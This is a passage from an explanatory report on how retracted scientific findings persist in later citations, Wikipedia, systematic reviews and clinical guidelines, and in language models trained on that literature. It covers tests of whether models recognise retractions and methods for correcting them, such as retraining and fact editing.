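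Retraction also made little difference to where in an article the citations appeared. Both before and after retraction, most were in introductions and discussions, and only about 5% of post-retraction citations were in methods sections. Many are probably passing references, and removing them would not change the citing article's conclusions. But they still present the finding as sound to readers, or to a model trained on the article.

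### A fraudulent trial and its descendants

In 2005 the journal *Chest* published a trial in which omega-3 supplements appeared to reduce inflammation in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a serious lung condition. The journal retracted it in 2008 for falsified data. Eleven years after the retraction, researchers were still citing the trial as evidence for the treatment.

Jodi Schneider, who also worked on the biomedical study, traced these citations with other colleagues. Hsiao and Schneider report that only five of the 112 post-retraction citations she examined mentioned the retraction. Her team also found 161 papers that cited at least one of 35 later papers describing the trial's methods or results. Of those 161 papers, 23 relied on information from the trial without citing it directly.

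A tool that compares reference lists with a list of retractions would miss this trial's influence on those 23 papers, because the false result reached them through papers that no journal had retracted. A false result could have reached company C's search in much the same way, through the 2022 review in the earlier example. The problem is worse when the intermediate paper is a medical review that has pooled the false data with real data. Tracing one trial's claim through two generations of papers took a research team a lot of work, so probably no one will do it routinely.

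### Whether retraction reduces citations

Many retracted papers eventually stop being cited. Hsiao and Schneider call a paper active in a given year if someone cited it in that year or later. The share of retracted papers that were active fell from 80% in 2013 to 25% in 2020.

Some of this fall comes from the definition of "active." A paper counted as active in 2013 if anyone cited it in the next seven years, but as active in 2020 only if someone cited it between January and August, when the data ended. Unretracted papers show the same pattern, falling from 60% to 26%. Most papers eventually stop attracting citations, so a drop in citations alone doesn't show that the retraction worked.

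Citations to the ophthalmology papers appeared to fall after retraction, from a median of four to a median of one, but the periods before and after were not of equal length. The researchers counted later citations only from a year after the retraction, to exclude authors who might not have heard about it. They compiled their list in June 2023, and journals had retracted 39 of the 151 papers in 2022, so those retracted late that year had no countable period. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) avoids this problem by including only papers retracted by 2015, which gives each one about five years of follow-up.

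Dinh and colleagues, as summarised by Hsiao and Schneider, provide stronger evidence that retraction reduces citations. They compared equal periods before and after retraction for 250 papers and found that citations fell for 240. Ageing alone probably doesn't explain such a widespread fall, because many biomedical papers are retracted within three years of publication, when a successful paper would normally still be gaining citations.

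The figures for microRNAs, small molecules that help to control genes, seem to show the opposite. Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024), in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, found that 887 retracted papers on the subject received 6,327 citations after retraction. About 30% of the cited papers had more citations after retraction than before.

Neither number shows that retraction failed. A paper retracted six months after publication and then followed for five years could easily collect most of its citations after retraction, even if the retraction had halved its citation rate. The total also depends heavily on 18 papers that received 31% of the citations, while 202 papers received none.

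To measure the effect of a retraction, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Suppose a paper gets ten citations a year before its retraction and four a year afterwards, a fall of 60%. If similar unretracted papers fell from ten to five over the same years, the retracted paper would have got about five without the retraction, so the retraction reduced its citations by about 20%.

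The choice of comparison papers matters too. Hsiao and Schneider matched retracted papers with others from the same years that had the same total number of citations, so their comparison can't measure how many citations a paper loses when it is retracted. Zhu and colleagues compared a random sample of 87 retracted papers with 1,620 others from the same journals and months with the same number of authors. They did not match the papers on earlier citations, which would have predicted later citations better.

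The retracted papers did not differ significantly from the comparison papers in citations after retraction, and the researchers concluded that retraction was not associated with fewer citations. With only 87 papers, however, the test could have missed a sizeable effect. The retracted papers also had only 0.62 times the comparison papers' odds of gaining more citations after the retraction date than before it (plausible range 0.40 to 0.96). Retraction therefore seems likely to have reduced citations somewhat, despite the researchers' conclusion. Of 478 later citations to the sample, only 19 (4%) came from articles that noted the retraction.

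The same study suggests that some of these citations come from papers that are themselves unreliable. Journals later retracted 12 of 414 articles that had cited a retracted paper (2.9%), but only 36 of 7,954 comparison articles (0.5%). Clearer labels on retracted papers might help careless authors avoid citing them, but would do little to stop paper mills from doing so.

In the newest count of citations to retracted papers, which covers all fields, Gracia (2026, *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*) drew 400 papers at random from nearly 53,000 retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex. Other works had cited 212 of these (53%) a year or more after retraction. The 397 papers averaged 5.6 such late citations, but the median was one, and one paper received 637 of the 2,210 total. OpenAlex had correctly marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so a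 missing label in that index can't be the main reason people cited them.

This count also has no comparison group, so it shows that late citation is common but not what retraction prevented. Gracia also had an AI model read 32 of the citing works. The model could confirm the citation in 24, which fell short of the standard set in advance. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the paper's results. Gracia, who co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool, treats these as individual cases, not as a rate.

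### When citing a retracted paper is reasonable

An author can have good reasons to cite a retracted paper. Someone who reviews all the trials of a drug should say which ones they left out and why. Historians of a field may need to mention a result that once mattered, and people who study fraud have to cite fraudulent papers. The journal editors' ICMJE recommendations allow such citations if they refer to the retraction.

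The best-known example is the 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that most citing authors were critical, and that only 8% of the citing works affirmed the paper. Between 2011 and 2018, after its full retraction, 72% of citations mentioned the retraction. Counting every citation after a retraction as a failure would wrongly include these warnings. Publicity seems to help, but few retractions get nearly as much as this one did.

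Acknowledging a retraction doesn't always mean rejecting the finding. In the biomedical study, 453 of the 722 passages that acknowledged a retraction cited the retracted paper as related work. One author noted that a study of a cancer drug had been retracted, then added that other evidence supported its findings. Using a retracted paper this way is fair if the other evidence is sound.

The reason for the retraction also matters. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, read 238 works that cited 15 retracted papers. They chose the papers with the most citations after retraction, so their results can't represent retracted papers in general. Most of the citations were positive. One of the 15 papers claimed that compounds in wine protect the heart, and its journal had retracted it over manipulated images. All 17 later works that the researchers could read cited its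 findings as legitimate.

Another of the 15 was a paper about textiles that its authors had already published elsewhere in identical form. Citing it credits the wrong version, but nothing in its retraction suggests that the result is false.

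## How retracted findings stay in encyclopedias and medical reviews

Readers of a paper that cites a retracted study can usually trace the finding back to that study. Encyclopedias and medical reviews go further than citing it, presenting the finding as established knowledge or averaging it with other results. Readers then believe it because they trust the encyclopedia or the review. The journal puts its retraction notice on the original paper, which few of those readers will open, and the finding stays in the encyclopedia or review until someone edits it.

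### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Shi and colleagues measured how long retracted findings last on the English Wikipedia. In the January 2026 version of their study, they matched the Retraction Watch database against Wikipedia's references and found 1,181 citations to 833 retracted papers. They searched about 824,000 past versions of the pages to find when editors added each citation and when, if ever, they dealt with it.

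| When an editor added the citation | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the retraction | 608 | 51.5% |
| After the retraction, with no warning in the text | 237 | 20.1% |
| After the retraction, with a warning in the text | 336 | 28.4% |

The first two rows add up to 845 citations, or 71.6%, that needed repair at some point. Editors added most of these before the cited paper was retracted. The 237 added after retraction are harder to excuse. Shi and colleagues suspect that some editors worked from saved PDFs or copied references from other papers without visiting the publisher's website.

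By October 2024, when the data end, editors had removed 464 of the 845 faulty citations and put a warning in the text for another 103. The remaining 278 were unrepaired, which is a third of the faulty citations and about a quarter of all citations to retracted papers.

Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* quotes Laura Kurek, a researcher who was not involved in the study, as saying that retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million scientific papers Wikipedia cites. Shi replied that the low share only reflects how rare retractions are. Kurek's figure is useful to a reader who wants to know whether a random citation is sound, but it doesn't measure how well editors repair the bad ones.

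Medicine stands out because about 2.2% of retracted papers in the health sciences appear on Wikipedia, compared with 0.64% of those that haven't been retracted. Prominent papers are more likely to appear on Wikipedia and probably also attract more of the scrutiny that leads to retraction, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that editors prefer bad medical research.

### How long repairs take

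Survival analysis estimates the time until an event, even when the event hasn't yet happened in every case. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live. A citation still unrepaired in October 2024 counts as having lasted at least until then, so the researchers don't have to leave it out or guess when someone will fix it.

Shi and colleagues started the clock at the retraction, or at the date an editor added the citation if that came later. The median time to repair for 762 faulty citations was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years. It varied enormously by field:

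| Field | Citations | Median time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 100 | 228 days |
| Social sciences | 60 | 724 days |
| Health sciences | 324 | 1,846 days |
| Life sciences | 278 | 2,720 days |

Wikipedia is surprisingly slow to fix its medical citations, given that an active group of volunteers looks after its medical articles. Shi and colleagues think there may be too many old citations for people to keep rechecking by hand.

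The strongest predictor of repair was a flag from RetractionBot, a program that volunteers run on Wikipedia. The bot downloads the Retraction Watch database, compares the identifiers of retracted papers with those in Wikipedia's references, and puts a red notice beside each match in the reference list. It doesn't change the text of the article, because a person has to decide whether to delete a citation, replace it or rewrite a section. An editor who has cited a retracted paper on purpose, for example in an account of the scandal, can switch the notice off.

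In any given week, editors were 2.34 times as likely to repair a flagged citation as a similar unflagged one, and 1.68 times as likely to repair a citation if the paper was free to read. Each increase of one standard deviation in a paper's citation count, measured on a logarithmic scale, was associated with about a 15% lower chance of repair. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors hesitate to challenge a paper that looks authoritative. The number of people who had edited the page made no clear difference, which fits poorly with the idea that errors disappear if enough people look at a page.

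These are all associations, since nobody assigned flags or free access at random. The bot's result is especially hard to interpret because of its history. The bot first ran in 2018 but stopped within months, after it wrongly marked several medical reviews as retracted, and another volunteer revived it about five years later. Most flagged periods are therefore probably recent, and retraction data also became easier to get in those years, so some of the faster repair might have happened without the bot. Similarly, a heavily cited paper may take more work to remove because it supports more of an article's text, whatever editors think of its authority. Still, a notice that identifies the exact reference with a problem very plausibly helps editors.

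The results also depend on a narrow definition of repair. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as repaired only if an editor removed it or put a visible warning in the main text. They didn't count the bot's red notice in the reference list, because many readers never look there. Yet the bot had flagged about 59% of the faulty citations while they were awaiting repair, so readers who checked the references would often have seen a warning well before the citation counted as repaired. The study also treated a citation as faulty if the article criticised the paper without mentioning its retraction. Under a looser definition, the median time to repair would be shorter than 3.68 years.

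The definition is also generous because it counts deleting a citation as a repair, even if the claim stays in the article. The study tracked only citations, and nobody seems to have checked what happened to the claims.

### How slow repair builds up a stock of errors

Slow repair means that errors accumulate. Suppose that editors have the same chance of repairing a faulty citation in every year of its life. The average time to repair is then longer than the median, because a few citations last for a very long time:

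average = median / ln 2 = 3.68 / 0.693 ≈ 5.3 years

If 100 new faulty citations appear each year, the number standing at any time eventually settles at

100 per year × 5.3 years ≈ 530

At that level, editors repair about 100 a year, just enough to match the new ones, so they could work steadily and never get the backlog below 530. The backlog builds gradually, reaching about 320 after five years and 450 after ten.

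The figure of 100 is invented, and the constant chance of repair is a simplification. That constant chance would leave about 60% of faulty citations unrepaired after 1,000 days, while Shi and colleagues estimate 67%. The fields also differ too much for one rate to fit them all. Repeating the calculation for each field and weighting by the number of citations gives an average of about 7.4 years before repair and a stock of about 740 unrepaired citations, so 530 is probably too low.

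The formula also implies that halving either the average repair time or the number of new faulty citations would halve the stock. If the bot's flag really multiplies the chance of repair by 2.34, and every faulty citation were flagged immediately, the stock would fall from 530 to about 230. Most faulty citations arise when a paper already cited on Wikipedia is retracted, so warning editors when they add a reference would prevent only the minority that cite a paper already retracted.

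### Retracted trials in medical reviews

A systematic review collects all the studies of a question that meet set criteria. Many include a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials into a weighted average. Doctors rely heavily on these reviews because an average over ten trials is usually more trustworthy than any one of them. But once a fabricated trial is part of the average, readers no longer see its result as a separate claim they could doubt.

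The largest study of this problem is VITALITY, published in the *BMJ* as *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched everything that cited 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included at least one of the trials in a meta-analysis. For 3,902 meta-analyses, they reproduced the published result and then reran the analysis without the retracted trials.

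| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Direction or significance | 20.6% |
| Direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

About four in five meta-analyses kept both their direction and their statistical significance after the retracted trials were removed. Small meta-analyses were more likely to change. The typical affected meta-analysis contained a single retracted trial, about a sixth of its studies, but in 5% of the affected meta-analyses every study had been retracted, so removing them left no evidence. Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% against 8.0%). Trials tend to record few harms, so one trial can easily change the combined result.

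Not all of these changes show that a retracted trial had misled anyone. Removing even a sound trial leaves less data, which can turn a barely significant result into a barely insignificant one. Xu and colleagues didn't remove comparable unretracted trials to see how often that happens, but one of their comparisons suggests that losing data explains some of the changes. The direction of the result changed in 8.5% of meta-analyses where the retraction involved problems with the data and in 8.0% where it didn't. If false data caused most of the changes, the gap should probably be wider, although retraction notices are often too vague to sort trials reliably.

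A smaller analysis from 2025 found a somewhat lower rate. Prescrire's *Retracted articles continue to do harm* reports that its authors recalculated 166 meta-analyses from 50 affected reviews. Statistical significance changed in 18 of the meta-analyses (11%), and the effect on the main outcome changed by at least half in 12.

### From reviews to guidelines

Xu and colleagues next looked for clinical guidelines, the documents doctors use to choose treatments. They found 157 that used evidence from the 68 reviews containing results that the retracted trials had substantially distorted. A guideline that used one of these reviews may or may not have relied on its distorted result, and one of their examples shows both possibilities.

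A 2006 review compared drugs that prevent nausea after surgery. Across 19 trials, it found that patients given droperidol were 36% more likely to feel sick than those given granisetron. Only three trials remained after the retracted ones were removed, and they showed no clear difference. A 2014 guideline cited the review but didn't use this comparison, so the error didn't affect the guideline. The review also found that droperidol caused no more dizziness than a placebo, but all eight trials behind that finding were later retracted. The guideline stated that the safety of anti-nausea drugs was "well established", partly because of valid meta-analyses. That may still be true, since doctors have used these drugs for decades, but the dizziness finding no longer supports it.

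Xu and colleagues also estimate that the 312 retracted trials included in at least one review contaminated about three reviews each, on average. More than three-quarters of the 1,330 retracted trials were never included in a review, and the average across all 1,330 is about 0.6 reviews per trial.

### Why reviews stay uncorrected

In the *BMJ* study, 38% of the affected reviews were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so their authors could have found the notice by checking. The rest were published before the retractions, so someone would have had to go back to the finished review to account for them.

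Reviews are rarely corrected after a retraction. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* puts the share at only 5%. *Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines?* quotes an older study by Avenell and colleagues, who followed 68 publications that cited a group of discredited trials. They judged that removing those trials would probably change the findings of 13 guidelines and reviews. By 2018 they could find only one publication whose authors seemed to have reassessed it.

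In 2026, Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes some of the most respected medical reviews, began systematically checking the trials in its reviews against the Retraction Watch database. Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them in Cochrane* (2026) reports that just under 1% of Cochrane's roughly 9,500 reviews include retracted studies in their analyses. That is fewer than 100 reviews, few enough for people to work through. According to Cochrane's *Guidance document to accompany flowchart to determine the impact of a study/studies*, its search methods generally keep out studies that journals have already retracted, but can't catch those retracted after a review is published.

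Cochrane will first put a note on each affected review to warn readers, then ask the authors to work out how the retracted studies affect the review. In one test case, a review of antioxidants for infertility, seven studies had been retracted and two more carried expressions of concern. The authors will exclude all nine from the next update. An automated tool flagged that review in December 2023, but the note did not appear until a year later. In the other test case, a 2016 review of fertility drugs for women with polycystic ovary syndrome, removing four retracted studies did not change the overall findings.

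Cochrane doesn't allow bad studies to be deleted from a review outside a full update, because a deletion can affect the statistics, the judgement of how certain the evidence is, and conclusions throughout the text. The review would also get a new publication date, and readers would assume that someone had searched for recent trials. Full updates are slow, so the review carries only a warning note in the meantime.

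Cochrane also found no agreement on when a review that includes retracted studies should itself be retracted. Some of the people it consulted thought a review should be retracted if 15% of its data came from a retracted study, others wanted more than 50%, and others thought retraction on these grounds would rarely be right. Cochrane decides case by case. That seems reasonable, but it means a review can lose a large share of its evidence without being listed in any database of retractions.

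### Circular sourcing

A false claim becomes even harder to remove when other sources seem to confirm it. In circular sourcing, one source takes a claim from another and then appears to confirm it, so a reader counts two independent sources when there is only one. Wikipedia's editors call this citogenesis, a name they took from a 2011 webcomic.

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. He had invented the name as a private joke. Over the next few years it appeared on hundreds of websites, in British newspapers and in a book from a university press. When the journalist Eric Randall traced the case in *The New Yorker* in 2014, the name was still in the Wikipedia article, which by then cited a 2010 story in the *Telegraph* as evidence.

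Everyone after Breves could have acted in good faith. A reporter looked up an animal, and an editor later found a published source for an unsourced name, as Wikipedia asks editors to do. Wikipedia's editors rate the *Telegraph* as generally reliable, so checking the source's rating would not have helped. Comparing dates helped because Randall found no use of the name online before the edit, and Wikipedia publicly records when each edit was made. Wikipedia's rules forbid citing a source that got its information from Wikipedia, but newspapers seldom say where they found an animal's nickname.

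Suppose a Wikipedia article cites a trial to say that a supplement prevents migraines, and a newspaper repeats the claim from Wikipedia. The journal then retracts the trial, RetractionBot flags the reference, and a conscientious editor replaces it with the newspaper story. The measure Shi and colleagues used would count the citation as repaired, but the article still makes the claim. Later checks against a list of retractions won't find it, because the new source isn't a scientific paper.

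## What trained models know about retracted papers

Developers can't correct a trained model the way an editor corrects an encyclopedia, so they have to hope that the model learned about a paper's retraction as well as its finding. Tests so far suggest that models usually don't, even when the paper is famous and the journal retracted it long before the training data ended.

### Why a model can miss a correction in its own training data

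Developers often publish a model's cutoff date, the date when they stopped collecting its training text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models' knowledge runs up to that date. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well various models predicted each version. A model predicts text better if it has seen something very similar in training, so the month it predicts best shows which version it mostly learned from. The researchers call that month the effective cutoff.

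Several models best match versions of Wikipedia that are years older than their newest training data. The training data for RedPajama, an openly documented model, included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted the articles as they stood in 2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from older versions that web crawls had picked up. A crawl made in 2023 can include copies of articles from as far back as 2016, because other websites copy Wikipedia and never update the copies. The software developers use to remove duplicates often misses copies that differ only in their spacing or citation numbers. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own website, but the model was still trained on Wikipedia articles copied to other sites.

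Three older models did match their stated cutoff date. All three were trained on the Pile, a collection whose builders deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When other developers removed the duplicates from the Pile, the model they trained on it had an earlier effective cutoff, because the older copies of Wikipedia in the web crawls then had more influence.

All these models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better. But the causes apply to retracted papers too. If Company A, from the example of the fabricated tablet trial, collects its medical literature again in 2025, it will get the journal's copy of the paper, now marked as retracted, along with any unmarked copies on other sites. The new model's stated cutoff will be later than the retraction, but much of what the model learns about the tablet will come from text written before the paper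 was retracted.

Retraction notices are also short and often separate from the paper, and some barely explain the retraction. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) looked at 6,018 preprints withdrawn for critical errors, and a language model judged that only 2,190 of the withdrawal comments (36%) clearly stated the error. A typical vague comment mentioned "some mistakes". A model could memorise such a comment without learning which finding is unreliable.

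Even a clear retraction notice may do little if it exists in only one wording. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of invented people. They note from their earlier work that when each person had only one biography, repeated many times, a model could memorise it word for word but answer almost no questions about it. Models could use the facts flexibly only when the training data expressed them in many different wordings. Hundreds of authors and journalists describe a popular finding in their own words, while websites mostly copy the retraction notice as it stands.

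Word order could also matter. Models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", a weakness known as the reversal curse. A model trained on notices headed "Retraction: [paper title]" might learn to produce the title after the word "retraction", but not to produce "retracted" when given the title. Nobody seems to have tested this on real notices, so it is a guess.

Most passages that cite a retracted paper do not mention the retraction. In biomedicine, about 17 omit it for every one that mentions it. Training rewards a model for predicting the text it is given, and most of the text that cites a retracted paper presents the finding as sound.

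### What GPT-4o mini made of 217 discredited papers

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tried to choose papers whose retractions a model was most likely to have learned about. They started with 56,705 papers that Retraction Watch or Scopus had flagged and picked those with the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. After they dropped papers without usable abstracts, 217 remained. Journals had retracted most of these and had corrected, replaced or expressed concern about most of the others.

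The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the title and abstract of each paper and asked it to judge the quality of the research using the criteria of the UK's national research assessment. They did this 30 times per paper. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. On average, 73% of the papers scored between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

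Another 27 papers scored below 2.5. The model's reasons were mostly plausible criticisms of weak methods or a lack of novelty, and five of its reports mentioned a controversial topic. The researchers couldn't rule out that something the model had learned about the retractions lowered these scores without appearing in the reports.

The model's training data ended in October 2023, and only eight of the 217 papers attracted their first serious criticism after that, so timing doesn't explain the result.

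For two other papers, the researchers had accidentally submitted the retraction notice as the abstract. The model gave these papers average scores of 1.01 and 1.13, close to the bottom of the scale. So it marked papers down heavily when it could read the notice, but not when it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

The computer scientist Debora Weber-Wulff was not convinced by the study's method. According to Horizons' *AI doesn’t recognise when an article has been retracted*, she blamed journals and universities for marking retractions so badly that people struggle to find them too. Poor marking is surely part of the problem, but it is a weaker explanation here because the researchers chose these papers for their publicity.

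### Sixty-one claims from retracted papers

Judging quality is an indirect test, so the same researchers also asked GPT-4o mini whether the findings themselves were true. They took 61 claims from retracted papers, excluding papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical breaches, and asked the model about each one ten times.

| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True, partly true or in line with research | 404 | 66% |
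| Debated or uncertain | 67 | 11% |
| Not established or not supported | 132 | 22% |
| False | 7 | 1% |

The model called 12 of the claims true in all ten attempts. One was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The species is based on a single fossil, which turned out to be a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. For five claims, the model's answer varied between attempts, from true to unproven or untrue.

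The model did better on prominent health topics. It consistently treated five claims as doubtful, three of which concerned COVID-19 and either ivermectin, masks or vaccines. OpenAI may have trained it to be careful about these subjects, or its training data may have included a lot of text disputing the claims. Either would suggest that a model can learn a correction that gets enough emphasis in training.

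The 66% figure needs careful interpretation because a retracted paper's claim can still be true, and Thelwall and colleagues could not check most of the 61 claims, which were often technical. They also didn't ask the model about comparable claims from sound papers. If it had endorsed 95% of those, the 66% would suggest that training had made it much less likely to endorse claims from retracted papers. The same rate for both would suggest that training had made no difference.

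Chauhan cites a separate study with a similar finding, in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers.

### Asking directly about retractions

The 2025 study did not ask the model whether a paper had been retracted because a user wouldn't ask, Thelwall told Khedkar in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. As a result, the study does not show whether the model lacked the information or just did not mention it.

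Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked three models directly whether articles had been retracted. The models ran offline, so they could not look anything up. He used 161 papers from the earlier set, all retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

| Model | Retractions recognised | Retractions denied |
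|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 88% |

The models' explanations were often wrong even when their answers were right. Gemma 3 correctly identified a famous superconductivity paper as retracted but gave data fabrication as a reason. According to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed the materials, measurements and data processing, and others had questioned the electrical data.

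Thelwall also ran the test on 34,070 articles from eight journals, nearly all of them unretracted. Given only titles and abstracts, the models wrongly claimed a retraction 28 times and answered correctly 48,803 times, an error rate of about 0.06%. With the full text the rate was 0.11%, but this excludes nearly half of the replies, in which the models gave no answer or didn't follow the required format. Some false claims came with elaborate invented notices, including one about overlapping text and faulty mathematics in an article that had been neither retracted nor copied.

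A 12% to 18% hit rate is poor, but it is far higher than 0.06%, so the models had clearly learned something about some of the retractions. That something isn't much use for screening papers. Suppose that 200 papers in a collection of 100,000 have been retracted, and that a model recognises 15% of these and wrongly flags 0.06% of the rest:

retracted papers flagged = 200 × 0.15 = 30

sound papers flagged = 99,800 × 0.0006 ≈ 60

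Two of every three warnings would be wrong. Among the papers that the model called sound, about 0.17% would be retracted, compared with 0.2% of the whole collection, so the user would have learned almost nothing from that answer. The hit rate would presumably be even lower for papers less famous than Thelwall's.

Chatbots in a different test identified more retracted papers but also raised many more false alarms. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes how Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. The list included 50 retracted and 50 unretracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with the most retractions on Retraction Watch's list. The rest were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's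 unretracted papers, but only about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes.

The gap between 18% and 4.5% suggests that the chatbots had learned about Boldt's reputation better than they had learned which of his papers journals had retracted. Source ratings have the same weakness. Distrusting everything by an author with so many retractions is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Metze's question. When he and his colleagues retested seven of the chatbots three months later, the chatbots gave different answers and described some papers as merely "worth double-checking".

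### Memory, or the text in front of the model

The prompt may also help explain why the offline models did so badly. Thelwall told them to answer from the title and abstract, and many of their replies were along the lines of "The provided text does not indicate the article has been retracted", which is true and follows the instruction. Perhaps the models had learned about many more of the retractions but were only searching the text for a warning. They usually found one when it was there. Three articles in the large set had "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and with the full text the three models got eight of the nine answers right.

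Thelwall suggests that the models either forget retractions or store them in a way that titles and abstracts seldom retrieve. The test with Boldt's papers slightly supports the idea, since chatbots given a plain list of references recognised more retractions. But that test involved different models and an unusually notorious author, and some of the chatbots may have searched the web.

Researchers asked GPT-4o mini whether 61 claims from retracted papers were true. They gave it no abstracts, so it had to answer from its weights, and it endorsed the claims two-thirds of the time. This is evidence that the model didn't know the papers had been retracted, although it might have learned of the retractions without connecting them to the papers' claims.

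A better test would be to ask the same model the same question with the title alone, with the abstract, and with an instruction to use everything it had learned. If the hit rate jumped from 15% to 60%, developers could fix much of the problem by changing the prompt, but if it hardly moved, they would have to change the weights. Both explanations probably hold to some extent, and the difference doesn't matter to a doctor who asks an ordinary question about a drug.

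Inspecting a paper's text is a poor substitute for remembering its retraction, because models report errors in too many papers to pick out the few that deserve retraction. Thelwall also asked the three models whether the published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods. Gemma 3 reported them in at least 97% of the articles from every journal, and the lowest rate for any model and journal was 58%.

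These models were much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which have probably learned about more retractions. Nobody seems to have repeated the offline test on the newer models.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Retracted findings are hard to trace through training data because many texts describe them in different words. A meaningless phrase is easier to trace. One example is "vegetative electron microscopy," which sounds like a laboratory technique but isn't one.

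Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper in a Springer Nature journal and flagged it online in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then found it in others. He suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" was directly across from "electron microscopy". Software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

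The phrase may also have come from a translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, scanning electron microscopy is a very common technique, and most of the papers had Iranian authors. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025) think both accidents happened. Faulty scans of two papers from the 1950s first produced the phrase, and decades later a translation error seems to have put it into two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers.

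The researchers tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving several models snippets of the original papers and looking at how each model continued them. Two early models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 consistently did. In one test of its successor, GPT-3.5, the phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the next most likely continuation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. The researchers compared what they knew of the models' training data and concluded that GPT-3 had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages.

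That inference is reasonable, but GPT-3 was also about a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and bigger models memorise more rare phrases. OpenAI has not published the full training data, so outsiders can't check. The test also shows only that a model will complete a scientific sentence with the phrase, not that it will describe the technique as real. A model trained on the news coverage might complete the sentence that way and still answer a direct question correctly.

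It is less clear whether the models then put the phrase into new papers. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, as more researchers began writing with AI, but repeated mistranslation or paper mills copying from each other would also explain the rise. The wording of a paper isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

The publishers' response shows how slowly even an obvious error leaves approved sources. Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024, citing nonstandard phrases among many other problems. MDPI corrected another. Elsevier at first defended the wording in a third as a way of conveying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was cellulose made by bacteria. It later issued a correction.

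Snoswell and colleagues point out that a developer could filter out every document containing the phrase, but this would also remove the articles that explain why it is nonsense. This is the easy case, because the error always appears in the same three words. A claim like "the tablet prevents flare-ups" can be worded in too many ways for a filter to search for them all.

### Retraining

The most thorough repair is to correct the collection and train a new model. The developer can remove retracted papers using the Retraction Watch database, put a warning on them, or add more text about the retractions. Large developers now release new models several times a year, so the wait for a corrected model is shorter than it used to be.

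Removing retracted papers from the training data is easier than removing their influence, because the articles, reviews and news stories that cite them remain. A model probably learned more about a retracted finding from these than from the paper itself. Deleting them all would be wasteful, since most contain plenty of sound material.

Adding text may work better. If a model needs to see a fact in many wordings, a developer could have another model rewrite each notice. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rewriting the same facts many times didn't reduce how much a model could learn, and sometimes increased it. Their models stored at least half as much as they could at best after 100 exposures to each fact. Suppose a developer wrote one 30-word sentence about each of the roughly 64,000 entries in the Retraction Watch database, in 100 different wordings:

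64,000 × 30 × 100 = 192 million words

That is a tiny fraction of a collection of several trillion words, so cost shouldn't be an obstacle. But it may not work for retractions. The experiments used small models and facts about invented people, which no other text contradicted, whereas a retraction is contradicted by everything written in support of the finding.

### Editing single facts

Retraining a large model to fix one error would be far too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to change single facts directly in the weights. The best-known method is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

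The researchers first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the location of the Space Needle, which it completed with "Seattle". Then they scrambled the model's internal signals for the name "Space Needle", so that it no longer gave the right answer, and restored the original signals one at a time to see which ones brought back "Seattle". The most important signals were in the middle layers, at the last fragment of the name.

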